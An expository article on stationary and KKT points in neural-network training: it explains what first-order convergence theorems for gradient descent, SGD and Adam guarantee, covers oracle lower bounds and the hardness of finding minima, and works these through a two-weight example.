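# Stationary points as the target of nonconvex training: what first-order guarantees do and do not establish

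## What are stationary points and KKT points?

A stationary point of a differentiable function is a point where the gradient is zero, so a very small step in any direction leaves the function's value unchanged to first order. Stationary points matter for neural networks because most theorems about training guarantee that an algorithm reaches one, at least approximately, and few guarantee a minimum. A Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point is the counterpart for problems with constraints on the parameters.

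A neural network computes its output from an input and a list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training searches for weights that make the training objective, or loss, small. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training data. If x is the list of n parameters and f(x) is the loss, training is the problem of minimising f over n-dimensional space, where n can be two (as in the example below) or many billions.

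Two derivatives describe what f looks like around a point. The gradient, ∇f(x), is the vector of the n partial derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and a small step d changes the loss by about ∇f(x)·d. The Hessian is the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives, and it describes curvature: along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue the loss bends upwards, and along one with a negative eigenvalue it bends downwards. Theorems about training usually also assume that the gradient cannot change too abruptly. A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved,

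‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

For a function with continuous second derivatives, this amounts to saying that no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds L in size anywhere.

A global minimum is a point where the loss is as low as possible. At a local minimum, the loss only has to be no higher than at any other point in some small neighbourhood, and a local maximum is the reverse. Every local minimum of a differentiable function is stationary, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove in *Mathematics of Data Science* as follows. Let x* be a local minimum, take any direction d, and define φ(t) = f(x* + td), the loss along the line through x* in that direction. Since φ has a local minimum at t = 0, its slope there is zero. By the chain rule, this slope equals ∇f(x*)·d. The gradient therefore has zero dot product with every direction, so it must be the zero vector.

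A stationary point need not be a local minimum. The function −x² has zero slope at 0, which is its maximum. The function x³ also has zero slope at 0, but it keeps decreasing to the left. In two dimensions, x² − y² is stationary at the origin, which is called a saddle because the function rises along one axis and falls along the other. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, steps against the gradient, so it stops if it lands exactly on any of these points.

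The Hessian can often tell the cases apart. At a local minimum it has no negative eigenvalue. In the other direction, a stationary point where all the eigenvalues are positive is a local minimum, and a strict one, meaning that every other point nearby has higher loss. Between these two statements there is a gap. At x = 0 the functions x⁴ and x³ both have zero first and second derivatives, yet x⁴ has a minimum there and x³ doesn't. A single negative eigenvalue, on the other hand, settles the matter against a minimum, and a stationary point that has one goes by the name of strict saddle. (The usual definition counts a maximum with downward curvature as a strict saddle too, since what matters is that a way down exists.)

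### A network with two weights

Nearly everything above shows up in a loss with just two parameters:

f(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The function f is the loss of about the smallest two-layer network, which multiplies its input by a and then by b. With a single training example whose input and target both equal 1, the output is ab and f is half the squared error. *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) opens with this case before studying much larger linear networks. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026), a study of gradient descent with finite steps, also uses it, as the smallest model that shows the different ways of splitting a product into factors.

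The network's output is linear in its input, but the loss is not convex in the weights. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Here the points (1,1) and (−1,−1) both have zero loss, but the origin, halfway between them, has loss ½. As a function of the product z = ab, the loss is ½(z − 1)², a convex parabola, so all of the nonconvexity comes from splitting one number into two weights.

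The partial derivatives are

∂f/∂a = (ab − 1)b and ∂f/∂b = (ab − 1)a.

Both partial derivatives are zero exactly when ab = 1 or a = b = 0, so the stationary points are the origin and every point on the hyperbola ab = 1. The loss is zero on both branches of the hyperbola, and since a squared error cannot be negative, every point on them is a global minimum. These minima form a continuum of different weights that give the same perfect fit, such as (1, 1), (2, ½) and (100, 0.01).

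To find out what sort of point the origin is, take the second derivatives. The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 in the two other places. At the origin it becomes

[ 0 −1 ]
[ −1 0 ],

with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The eigenvector for −1 is (1,1), so the loss should fall when both weights grow together, and it does: f(t,t) = ½(1 − t²)², which is below ½ for small t other than zero. The eigenvector for 1 is (1,−1), and f(t,−t) = ½(1 + t²)² climbs. The origin is a strict saddle with loss ½. No local minimum with a loss above zero exists anywhere in this landscape, so the saddle is the only stationary point that isn't a solution.

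The Hessian test is less conclusive at the minima. Where ab = 1, the eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0, with the zero eigenvalue corresponding to the direction along the hyperbola, where the loss is constant. A test that requires strictly positive eigenvalues would miss these points, although each is a global minimum.

The gradient is also small near the origin. Its length is |ab − 1|·√(a² + b²), which close to the origin is roughly the distance to it. At (0.01, 0.01) the gradient has length about 0.014, and the loss is still within 0.0001 of its value at the saddle. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, points out the resulting plateau in a linear network of the same kind. Such a point is hard to distinguish from one close to a minimum by the gradient's length alone.

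### Small gradients and nearby stationary points

An algorithm that runs for a finite time on a computer rarely hits a stationary point exactly, so theorems aim for something weaker. An ε-stationary point is a point where the gradient's length is at most ε:

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε.

Having a small gradient and lying close to an exact stationary point are different properties, and a point can have either without the other. *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points* (Ahmadi and Hall, 2026) defines them separately, using "critical point" as another name for a stationary point. An approximate critical point has a small gradient, while a near critical point lies within distance ε of a point where the gradient is exactly zero. The paper explains the difference through the problem of minimising the gradient's length, which an exact stationary point solves. An approximate critical point nearly attains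 the best value in that problem, while a near critical point lies close to a solution.

A point with a small gradient need not be near a stationary point. The function e^(−x) always slopes downwards and has no stationary point, but at x = 10 its slope is already smaller than 0.00005 in size, and further out it drops below any positive ε. More generally, as Ahmadi and Hall note, citing a 1974 result of Ivar Ekeland, every differentiable function with a lower bound has ε-stationary points for every positive ε. Almost all losses have a lower bound, since a measure of error typically cannot go below zero. Even when an exact stationary point exists, it may be far away. The only stationary point of f(x) = x²/2,000,000 is x = 0, yet at x = 1,000 the slope is just 0.001.

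In the two-weight network, a point can be close to a stationary point and still have a large gradient. The point (100, 0.02) is only 0.01 from the global minimum (100, 0.01), but its gradient has length about 100. The product of its weights is 2 instead of 1, and its loss is ½, the same as at the saddle. The gradient is so large because the valley is steep, with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness, about 10,000 at that minimum. For an L-smooth function, a point within distance δ of a stationary point has a gradient no longer than Lδ, so nearness does give a small gradient once L is known. The two-weight loss is not L-smooth over the whole plane for any fixed L, because a² and b² in its Hessian grow without limit.

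For this particular loss, a small gradient does imply that a stationary point is nearby. If ε is at most ½, a short calculation shows that every ε-stationary point lies within 2ε of either the origin or the hyperbola. That bound depends on the formula for this loss, and the definition of an ε-stationary point does not guarantee a similar bound for a general loss.

The value of ε is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 multiplies every gradient by 1,000 without moving any stationary point, so a gradient length of 0.01 may be tiny for one loss and large for another. For this reason, Ahmadi and Hall state their results relative to the size of the function's coefficients.

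### Constraints and the KKT conditions

So far the weights could take any value. Suppose now that they must satisfy inequalities, which we can always write as g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≤ 0. A point that satisfies them all is feasible, and a constraint that holds with equality at a point is tight there. The best feasible point may lie on the boundary of the feasible set, where the gradient of f need not be zero because moving outside the set could lower the loss further.

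The KKT conditions describe that situation. In the form that Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, use, a feasible point x is a KKT point if there are numbers μ₁, …, μₘ, the multipliers, such that

- every μᵢ ≥ 0,
- ∇f(x) + μ₁∇g₁(x) + … + μₘ∇gₘ(x) = 0,
- μᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 for every i.

The last line, complementary slackness, requires the multiplier of any constraint that is not tight to be zero, so only tight constraints can contribute to the sum in the second line. If no constraint is tight, the second line reduces to ordinary stationarity, ∇f(x) = 0. At an ε-KKT point, the sum in the second line has length at most ε rather than exactly zero.

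In plain words, no feasible direction lowers the objective to first order. To see why, take a direction d that doesn't increase any tight constraint to first order, so that ∇gᵢ(x)·d ≤ 0 for each of them. Multiply the second line by d and rearrange:

∇f(x)·d = −(μ₁∇g₁(x)·d + … + μₘ∇gₘ(x)·d).

Each product on the right is zero or negative, so with the minus sign in front, the right side is at least zero, and a small step along d cannot reduce the loss to first order. Conversely, if no such direction reduces the loss to first order, then suitable multipliers exist by Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. Kuhn and Tucker based their proof on this lemma in *Nonlinear Programming* (1951). William Karush had found the same conditions more than ten years earlier in an unpublished master's thesis.

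The directions in this argument come from the gradients of the constraints, which give only a linear approximation to the boundary. The directions in which one can actually move, to first order, form what *First-Order Optimality Conditions for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints* (2026) and other texts call the tangent cone. At a local minimum, no direction in the tangent cone is a descent direction. But the linear approximation can include directions outside the tangent cone, and the minimum may then fail the KKT conditions.

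An example from Kuhn and Tucker is still taught, for instance in the MIT lecture notes *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions* (Farina, 2025). The problem is to minimise −x over the points in the plane with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ (1 − x)³. The feasible region narrows to a cusp at (1,0), which is the minimum because x cannot exceed 1. The objective's gradient there is (−1,0), while the tight constraints have gradients (0,1) and (0,−1). No combination of these vertical vectors can cancel a horizontal one, so the minimum is not a KKT point. The curved edge is tangent to the line y = 0 at the cusp, so linearising the two tight constraints there allows the whole line, including points with x > 1 that lie outside the feasible region.

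A constraint qualification is an assumption that rules this out. One common version requires the gradients of the tight constraints to be linearly independent. If all the constraints are linear, we need no further assumption, because the straight-line approximation is exact. Under any such qualification, every local minimum is a KKT point, just as every unconstrained local minimum is stationary.

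### The example in a box

If the two weights are restricted to the box 0 ≤ a ≤ ½, 0 ≤ b ≤ ½, their product ab is at most ¼, so the network can no longer fit its target. The lowest loss in the box is at the corner (½,½), where f = ½(¾)² = 0.28125. Each component of the gradient there is (¼ − 1)·½ = −0.375, so the corner is far from stationary in the ordinary sense, and without the box both weights would keep growing.

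It is nevertheless a KKT point. The tight constraints are a − ½ ≤ 0 and b − ½ ≤ 0, with gradients (1,0) and (0,1). Give each of them the multiplier 0.375, and give the two lower bounds, which are slack, the multiplier zero. Then

(−0.375, −0.375) + 0.375·(1,0) + 0.375·(0,1) = (0,0),

and all the conditions hold. Any move that stays in the box lowers a or b or both, and so raises the loss.

Kuhn and Tucker interpreted the multipliers as prices. Here, the multiplier 0.375 is the rate at which the best loss in the box falls as the upper bound on the weight a is raised. Raising that bound from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the best loss by about 0.375 × 0.01, from 0.28125 to 0.27751.

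The box contains one other KKT point, the origin. The gradient of the loss is zero there, so multipliers of zero satisfy every condition. Within the box, ab lies between 0 and ¼, so the loss never exceeds ½, its value at the origin. The origin therefore ties for the worst point in the box, while the other KKT point is the best.

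## What does a convergence theorem for gradient descent prove?

Gradient descent starts at some weights x₀ and repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ),

where the positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. The standard convergence theorem applies to any L-smooth loss with a lower bound, convex or not. Write Δ for the initial excess loss, the difference between f(x₀) and the greatest lower bound of f. With η = 1/L, gradient descent comes to at least one ε-stationary point within 2LΔ/ε² steps. The proof is short, and the theorems for noisy gradients and for more elaborate optimisers mostly follow the same pattern.

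### From smoothness to a step count

Suppose we move from x to x + d in a straight line. After a fraction t of the move, the slope of the loss along d is ∇f(x + td)·d. By then the gradient has changed by at most Lt‖d‖, so the slope is at most Lt‖d‖² above its initial value. Integrating the slope from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the descent lemma:

f(x + d) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d + (L/2)‖d‖².

In other words, the loss stays below a parabola that touches it at x. For a gradient step, d = −η∇f(x), and the lemma becomes

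f(x − η∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x)‖².

Any step size below 2/L therefore lowers the loss, unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L).

Now add up the decreases over N steps. Their total cannot exceed Δ, because the loss has no further to fall, so the squared gradient norms at the first N iterates sum to at most 2LΔ. The smallest of them is no larger than their average, which gives

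smallest ‖∇f(xₖ)‖² ≤ 2LΔ/N.

The right side is at most ε² once N reaches 2LΔ/ε².

If L = 10, the initial excess loss is 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 × 10 × 2 / 0.0001 = 400,000 steps. Every step from a point with a gradient longer than 0.01 lowers the loss by at least 0.000005, and the loss can fall by at most 2 in total, so there can be at most 400,000 such steps. Requiring a gradient ten times smaller multiplies the bound by a hundred, to 40 million steps.

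Gradient descent can reach a small gradient much sooner than the theorem guarantees. The two-weight loss f(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)² is not L-smooth over the whole plane, but the proof needs smoothness only along the segments between successive iterates. If a run starts at (0.01, 0.01) with a step size of 0.1, the weights stay equal and climb towards (1,1). Along this path the Hessian's eigenvalues never exceed 2 in absolute value, so L = 10 is a valid choice. With Δ just under ½, the theorem guarantees a gradient norm below 0.01 within almost 100,000 steps, but the run reaches it in about 70.

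### Noisy gradients

Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the training data, which is usually too much computation to repeat at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) extends the theorem to such estimates, under the assumptions that the estimate equals the true gradient on average and that its mean squared error is at most σ².

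Their proof puts the noisy step into the same descent lemma. Averaging over the noise removes the term that is linear in it, but the squared term remains and can add up to Lη²σ²/2 to the loss at each step. For a constant step size of at most 1/L, summing over N steps gives

average of E‖∇f(xₖ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηN) + Lησ²,

where E denotes the expected value. A longer run shrinks the first term but not the second. To make both small, the step size has to fall in proportion to 1/√N, and balancing the two terms leads to about 8LΔσ²/ε⁴ steps. With the same L, Δ and ε as before and σ = 1, that is 16 billion steps instead of 400,000, at a step size of 0.000005. (Ghadimi and Lan use ε for the squared gradient norm, so the rate appears in their paper as 1/ε².)

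The bound is on an average over the whole run. To get a bound for a single point, Ghadimi and Lan return an iterate chosen at random, with equal probabilities when the step size is constant. The expected squared gradient norm at that iterate equals the average above. Finding the iterate with the smallest gradient instead would take extra samples, because the true gradients are unknown. Averaging the iterates themselves, which is common in convex problems, can fail badly in nonconvex ones. For example, the average of the perfect solutions (1,1) and (−1,−1) is the saddle at the origin.

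Even if the expected squared gradient norm is ε², up to one run in ten could also return a point whose gradient norm exceeds 3ε. Ghadimi and Lan reduce this risk by repeating the run a few times, estimating the gradient at each returned point from fresh samples, and keeping the point with the smallest estimated gradient norm.

The assumption of bounded variance can fail even in the two-weight network. Suppose the target is 1 plus random noise with variance s². The error in the gradient is then the noise times (−b, −a), so its variance is s²(a² + b²), which exceeds any fixed σ² when the weights are large enough. If the variance is allowed to grow with the square of the distance from the starting point, the worst-case complexity for smooth losses rises to at least order ε⁻⁶.

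In *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Stochastic (L₀,L₁)-Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, Liang and Luo (2026) let the curvature grow with the gradient, up to L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖, and allow heavy-tailed noise with a finite p-th moment for some 1 < p ≤ 2. They establish the best possible order for the number of gradient estimates needed to reach a gradient norm of ε, and show that SGD attains it if each estimate is rescaled to a fixed length. The order is still ε⁻⁴ for p = 2 and rises to ε⁻⁵ for p = 1.5. Even this wider class excludes the two-weight loss, because the gradient is zero along its hyperbola of minima, which limits the permitted curvature to L₀, while the actual curvature there is unbounded.

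### Adam

Adam, a standard optimiser for large networks, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Two numbers between 0 and 1, β₁ and β₂, determine how slowly older gradients lose influence on these averages.

In 2018 Reddi and colleagues showed that for any fixed β₁ < √β₂ there is a problem on which Adam diverges. Yet the settings that work in practice satisfy this condition. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to the order of the choices. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then construct a problem, whereas practitioners start with a problem and then tune β₁ and β₂. For a fixed problem, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) proves that Adam converges if β₂ is large enough and can diverge if it is small. The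 threshold depends on the problem, and the region of (β₁, β₂) where Adam can diverge grows with the number of terms in the loss.

*Simple Convergence Proof of Adam From a Sign-like Descent Perspective* (2025) shows that with β₁ and β₂ close enough to 1, the gradient norm falls in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T steps. Reaching a gradient norm of ε therefore takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps, the same as for SGD. The proof allows both curvature and noise to grow with the gradient. Earlier proofs of nearly this rate required settings that make Adam average squared gradients almost evenly over the whole history, which makes it nearly the same as AdaGrad, an older method.

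*Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026) proves bounds that hold with high probability in a single run when curvature grows like a power of the gradient norm. Its results in expectation depend on that power, with a guarantee for powers below 1 and a lower bound for powers from 1 up to 2. For losses with kinks, *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) proves the first finite-time rate for the original algorithm, though with a random factor in the learning rate that practical implementations don't have.

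All of these theorems have the same kind of conclusion as the one for gradient descent. The theory so far does not explain why anyone would prefer Adam to SGD, at least not through the exponent of ε.

### Why no method can do much better

Could a cleverer algorithm find a small gradient in far fewer steps? The usual way to answer is to count queries. An algorithm chooses a point, an oracle returns the loss and the gradient there, and the oracle complexity is the number of such queries in the worst case. (This leaves aside how much computation the algorithm does between queries.)

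For L-smooth losses, Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2019), in *Lower bounds for finding stationary points I*, proved that every algorithm needs on the order of LΔ/ε² queries on some loss. Gradient descent is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. Their hard losses are chains that hide their coordinates, an idea that goes back to a convex example of Yurii Nesterov's:

½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)² + ½(x₂ − x₃)² + …

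At the origin, only the first partial derivative is nonzero, so gradient descent moves only x₁. The second partial derivative then becomes nonzero, then the third, and so on, with each query revealing one more coordinate.

Carmon and colleagues construct a nonconvex function of T coordinates, linked in a chain, whose gradient is longer than 1 whenever any coordinate is smaller than 1 in size. An algorithm that moves only along coordinates where an earlier gradient was nonzero needs at least T queries to find a small gradient. The excess loss at the start is at most 12T, or 12 per coordinate. If the function is rescaled so that its curvature is at most L and the gradients along the way are only just longer than ε, the excess loss per coordinate becomes a constant times ε²/L. An initial excess loss of Δ then allows a chain of about LΔ/ε² coordinates, so the algorithm needs at least about that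 many queries. The upper bound came from a similar calculation, in which each step of gradient descent reduces the loss by at least ε²/(2L) while the gradient is longer than ε.

Guessing the hidden coordinates doesn't help a deterministic algorithm, because one can rotate the chain so that every guess is wrong. A random rotation does the same to randomised algorithms with high probability. Second and higher derivatives don't help either, because near each query the loss is flat in the coordinates further down the chain. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2025) find in *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* that even when an algorithm can make polynomially many queries in parallel in each round, the number of rounds still has order ε⁻² in high dimension.

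Noise makes the chain slower to uncover. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) uses an oracle that reveals the next coordinate with a small probability q and otherwise returns zero for it. The true partial derivative is about ε, so the oracle must return ε/q when it reveals the coordinate to be right on average. The variance is then about ε²/q, so q can be as small as ε²/σ² if the variance is to stay below σ². With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, each link takes around 10,000 queries. Multiplying the length of the chain by this waiting time, where in convex problems the optimisation and noise terms would be added, gives LΔσ²/ε⁴, which matches the upper bound for SGD.

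Better rates require further assumptions. If an algorithm can evaluate the same random batch at two points, and the difference between the two estimates is on average at most proportional to the distance between the points, the number of gradient estimates needed falls to order ε⁻³. Methods that exploit this are called variance-reduction methods, and Arjevani and colleagues show that ε⁻³ is also optimal under these assumptions.

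Without noise, algorithms can use fewer queries if the Hessian also changes at a limited rate. One algorithm runs accelerated gradient descent while the loss behaves like a convex function. When it detects a violation of convexity, it uses the violation to lower the loss. This takes about ε^(−7/4) queries, or ε^(−5/3) if the third derivatives also change at a limited rate. For years nobody knew whether these exponents were the best possible, because the lower bounds that Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower bounds for finding stationary points II* were only ε^(−12/7) and ε^(−8/5), respectively.

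*Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) closed both gaps for deterministic algorithms, using a construction found with the help of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The construction replaces each coordinate of the chain with a block of coordinates. Information enters a block at one end, and the nonconvex part of the loss depends only on coordinates towards the other end, so an algorithm must work through the block layer by layer.

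Two papers from October 2026 extend the result to randomised algorithms. Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), in *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness*, prove a lower bound with exponent 3/2 + 1/(2p) when derivatives up to order p change at limited rates. The exponent is 7/4 for p = 2, 5/3 for p = 3, and smaller for larger p. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Randomized First-Order Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, prove a lower bound with exponent 5/3 for every finite p ≥ 3. An automated research system built on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the work for the second paper.

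| What changes at a limited rate | Gradients | Optimal order | At ε = 0.01, without constants | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | exact | ε⁻² | 10,000 | Carmon and colleagues |
| Gradient and Hessian | exact | ε^(−7/4) | 3,200 | Zhou |
| Derivatives up to the third | exact | ε^(−5/3), up to a logarithm | 2,200 | Zhou |
| Gradient | noisy | ε⁻⁴ | 100,000,000 | Arjevani and colleagues |
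| Gradient, and each batch's estimate on average | noisy | ε⁻³ | 1,000,000 | Arjevani and colleagues |

All of these lower bounds hold only in high dimensions, because the chain has to grow longer as ε shrinks. In two dimensions, Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki find an ε-stationary point with about ε^(−4/3) randomised gradient queries by narrowing down a region that must contain one. Networks have far too many weights for such methods, but their losses are not built to be hard chains, and the lower bounds don't rule out fast progress on any particular network. Smoothness also matters. For losses with kinks and a suitably weakened notion of stationarity, noise does not change the optimal order, according to *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026).

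### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem bounds the smallest gradient of the run, which need not be the last. If the two-weight network starts at (0.005, 0.005), again with a step size of 0.1, the first gradient has length 0.007. The starting point is therefore already 0.01-stationary and meets the theorem's guarantee before any training. Fifty steps later the loss has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.27, but the gradient is longer than 0.5, so the point with the smaller gradient has the higher loss.

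Over an infinite run with exact gradients, the gradient norm tends to zero because the sum of its squares is finite. This doesn't give a step after which the norm stays below ε. The norm can exceed ε at most 2LΔ/ε² times, but some of those times may come very late.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the weights converge. The proof limits the sum of the squared step lengths to 2Δ/L, but steps of length 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have a finite sum of squares and still cover an infinite distance. For example, the loss of a one-weight classifier on a single example can be log(1 + e^(−x)). Its slope is negative everywhere, so gradient descent increases x without bound while the gradient tends to zero.

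If the weights do converge, they may converge to a poor point. From (½, −½), gradient descent with a small step size keeps the weights equal and opposite while shrinking both toward zero, so it converges to the saddle, where the loss is ½. From (½, ½), it converges to a global minimum. The theorem gives the same guarantee for both runs.

The theorem also puts no useful limit on the final loss, except that gradient descent with exact gradients and a step size of 1/L never raises it. This limitation applies to convex functions too. On the very flat convex bowl x²/2,000,000, a million steps with a step size of 0.1, starting from x = 2,000 and a loss of 2, would reduce x by only about a tenth. Carmon and colleagues prove more generally that if we know only the initial excess loss and L, then for any deterministic first-order method there are convex quadratics on which even a slight improvement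 in the loss takes arbitrarily long. The same assumptions still allow a bound on the gradient. Theorems about convex problems can bound the loss because they usually also assume that the start is within a known distance of a minimum.

### The same function with a different gradient

The gradient norm also depends on which weights we use to represent a function. In the two-weight network, any two settings with product ab = 0.9 compute the same function, multiplying the input by 0.9, and have the same loss, 0.005. With equal weights, a = b ≈ 0.949, the gradient has length 0.1 × √1.8 ≈ 0.13. At (9, 0.1) its length is about 0.90, so for ε = 0.2 only the first point is ε-stationary. By making the weights more unequal while keeping their product fixed, we can make the gradient as long as we like without changing the function.

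The safe step size changes too. At equal weights, a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.005 to about 0.0034. At (9, 0.1), the same step moves the weights to about (9.001, 0.19), where their product is 1.71, and raises the loss from 0.005 to about 0.25. The curvature there is about 81, so L = 10 no longer bounds it and the descent lemma does not apply with that L.

Any change of variables has this effect to some degree. If we measure a weight in units a thousand times larger, the partial derivative with respect to it becomes a thousand times larger. A zero gradient stays zero under a smooth, invertible change of variables whose matrix of derivatives is also invertible, so such a change preserves the exact stationary points and affects only which points count as approximately stationary.

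Replacing the single weight z with the product ab of two weights is not invertible, and it changes the exact stationary points. The loss has slope −1 in z at z = 0, so that point is not stationary. By the chain rule, the gradient in (a, b) is the slope in z times (b, a). This gradient is zero at a = b = 0 whatever the slope is, which creates the saddle there.

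## Why aim for stationary points rather than minima, and how hard is each to find?

Theorems about training guarantee a small gradient because, for nonconvex losses in general, nobody can guarantee much more. Finding a global minimum can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of weights, and even deciding whether a given point is a local minimum can be intractable. A small gradient is easy to check, and gradient descent finds a point with one in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the number of weights. How hard stationary points are to find still depends on the accuracy one wants and on what one assumes about the loss.

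### Searching for the lowest point

*Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) states a classical lower bound on the number of queries needed to find a point whose value is within ε of the minimum. It applies to functions on the cube [0,1]^d whose value changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. For ε < L/2, every deterministic algorithm that works by querying function values needs at least N^d queries on some such function, where N is L/(2ε) rounded down.

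To see why, we can cut the cube into N^d equal cells. If every query so far has returned zero, the function could be zero everywhere, or it could be zero except for a dip of depth L/(2N), which is at least ε, at the centre of a cell that has not been queried. The algorithm cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to query essentially every cell. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, N is 10, which means 100 queries in two dimensions, 10 billion in ten and 10^100 in a hundred. Gradients would not help, because the function is flat at every point queried so far. Choosing cells at random would not help much, since it still takes about half of them on average to find the dip.

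Smoothness reduces the exponent, but the exponent still grows with the dimension. In a 1983 book, Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved that if the derivatives up to order p are bounded, the worst-case number of evaluations needed to find an approximate global minimum still grows at least like (1/ε)^(d/p). Carmon and colleagues give this bound as their reason for studying stationary points instead. For a network with a million weights, the number is unmanageable at any plausible p.

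A stationary point of the function with the hidden dip is easy to find, because the function is flat almost everywhere and the first query nearly always lands on one.

Convex functions avoid the problem because their value and gradient at one point give a lower bound everywhere. A convex function never falls below any of its tangent lines, so a point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. Without convexity or some substitute for it, a query in one cell may give no information about the next.

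These bounds treat the loss as a black box. But a network's loss has a formula that an algorithm might exploit, and complexity theory covers that case. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a polynomial in the length of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class of those where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ. If they do, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

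Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-Complete Problems in Quadratic and Nonlinear Programming*, give a short argument that global minimisation is NP-hard even for quadratic functions. It starts from the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete: given positive integers d₁, …, dₙ and a target d₀, do some of the integers add up to the target? Now minimise

(d₁y₁ + … + dₙyₙ − d₀)² + y₁(1 − y₁) + … + yₙ(1 − yₙ)

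over 0 ≤ yⱼ ≤ 1. No term can be negative there. The terms yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) are all zero only if every yⱼ is 0 or 1, and then the square is zero only if the chosen integers add up to d₀. So the minimum is zero if a suitable subset exists and positive otherwise. For the integers 3, 5 and 8 with target 11, the point (1, 0, 1) reaches zero. With target 12 no point does. The formula is in plain view, and it still doesn't make the minimum easy to find.

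Murty and Kabadi also expressed Fermat's Last Theorem, still unproven in 1987, as a minimisation problem in which the loss reaches zero only if the theorem is false.

### Recognising a local minimum

Aiming for a local minimum instead of a global one does not necessarily make a nonconvex problem tractable. Murty and Kabadi showed that even checking whether a point is a local minimum can be intractable. They also complained that many textbooks and software manuals left readers with the impression that algorithms for nonconvex problems converge to local minima.

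The Hessian settles the question at a stationary point if all its eigenvalues are positive or if one of them is negative. The difficulty lies in between. Take a symmetric n-by-n matrix M of integers and define

h(z) = Σ Mᵢⱼ zᵢ² zⱼ²,

where the sum runs over all i and j from 1 to n. The partial derivative with respect to zᵢ is 4zᵢ times the sum of Mᵢⱼzⱼ² over j. It has degree three, so it vanishes at z = 0, and the second derivatives, which have degree two, vanish there as well. The origin is a stationary point where the Hessian test gives no information.

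Substituting xᵢ = zᵢ² turns h into xᵀMx, where no entry of x is negative. The matrix M is copositive if xᵀMx ≥ 0 for every such x. If M is copositive, h is never negative, so the origin, where h = 0, is a minimum. If M is not copositive, h(z) is negative for some z. Since h(tz) = t⁴h(z), h is then also negative at points arbitrarily close to the origin. The origin is therefore a local minimum exactly when M is copositive.

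A case with three weights shows why this is hard to check. Let M have 1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. If z₃ = 0, then h = (z₁² − z₂²)², which is never negative. The same holds if either of the other weights is zero, so changing only one or two weights from the origin never lowers h. But if all three weights equal s, then h = 3s⁴ − 6s⁴ = −3s⁴, which is negative for any nonzero s.

With more weights, lowering the loss may require changing a particular large group of them together. We can describe this with a graph that has one vertex for each weight. The matrix M has Mᵢⱼ = −1 if an edge joins vertices i and j, and t − 1 otherwise, including on the diagonal. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. A 1965 theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that M is copositive exactly when the graph has no clique of more than t vertices. (The example above is a triangle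 with t = 2.) Deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size is NP-complete. Murty and Kabadi's proof uses subset sum instead.

A single z with h(z) < 0 is enough to prove that the origin is not a local minimum. Proving that it is a local minimum requires ruling out every direction, and nobody knows a short way to do that in general. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP, and recognising a local minimum is coNP-hard, which is a worst-case result. For random matrices with ones on the diagonal and other entries distributed symmetrically around zero, Murty and Kabadi suspected that the origin is rarely a local minimum.

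Finding a local minimum, like checking whether a given point is one, is NP-hard for certain simple problems. Ahmadi and Hall cite a proof of this for quadratic functions under linear constraints. Reaching even a bad local minimum can therefore be hard, and they use the result to correct the common view that nonconvex optimisation is hard mainly because algorithms get trapped in bad local minima.

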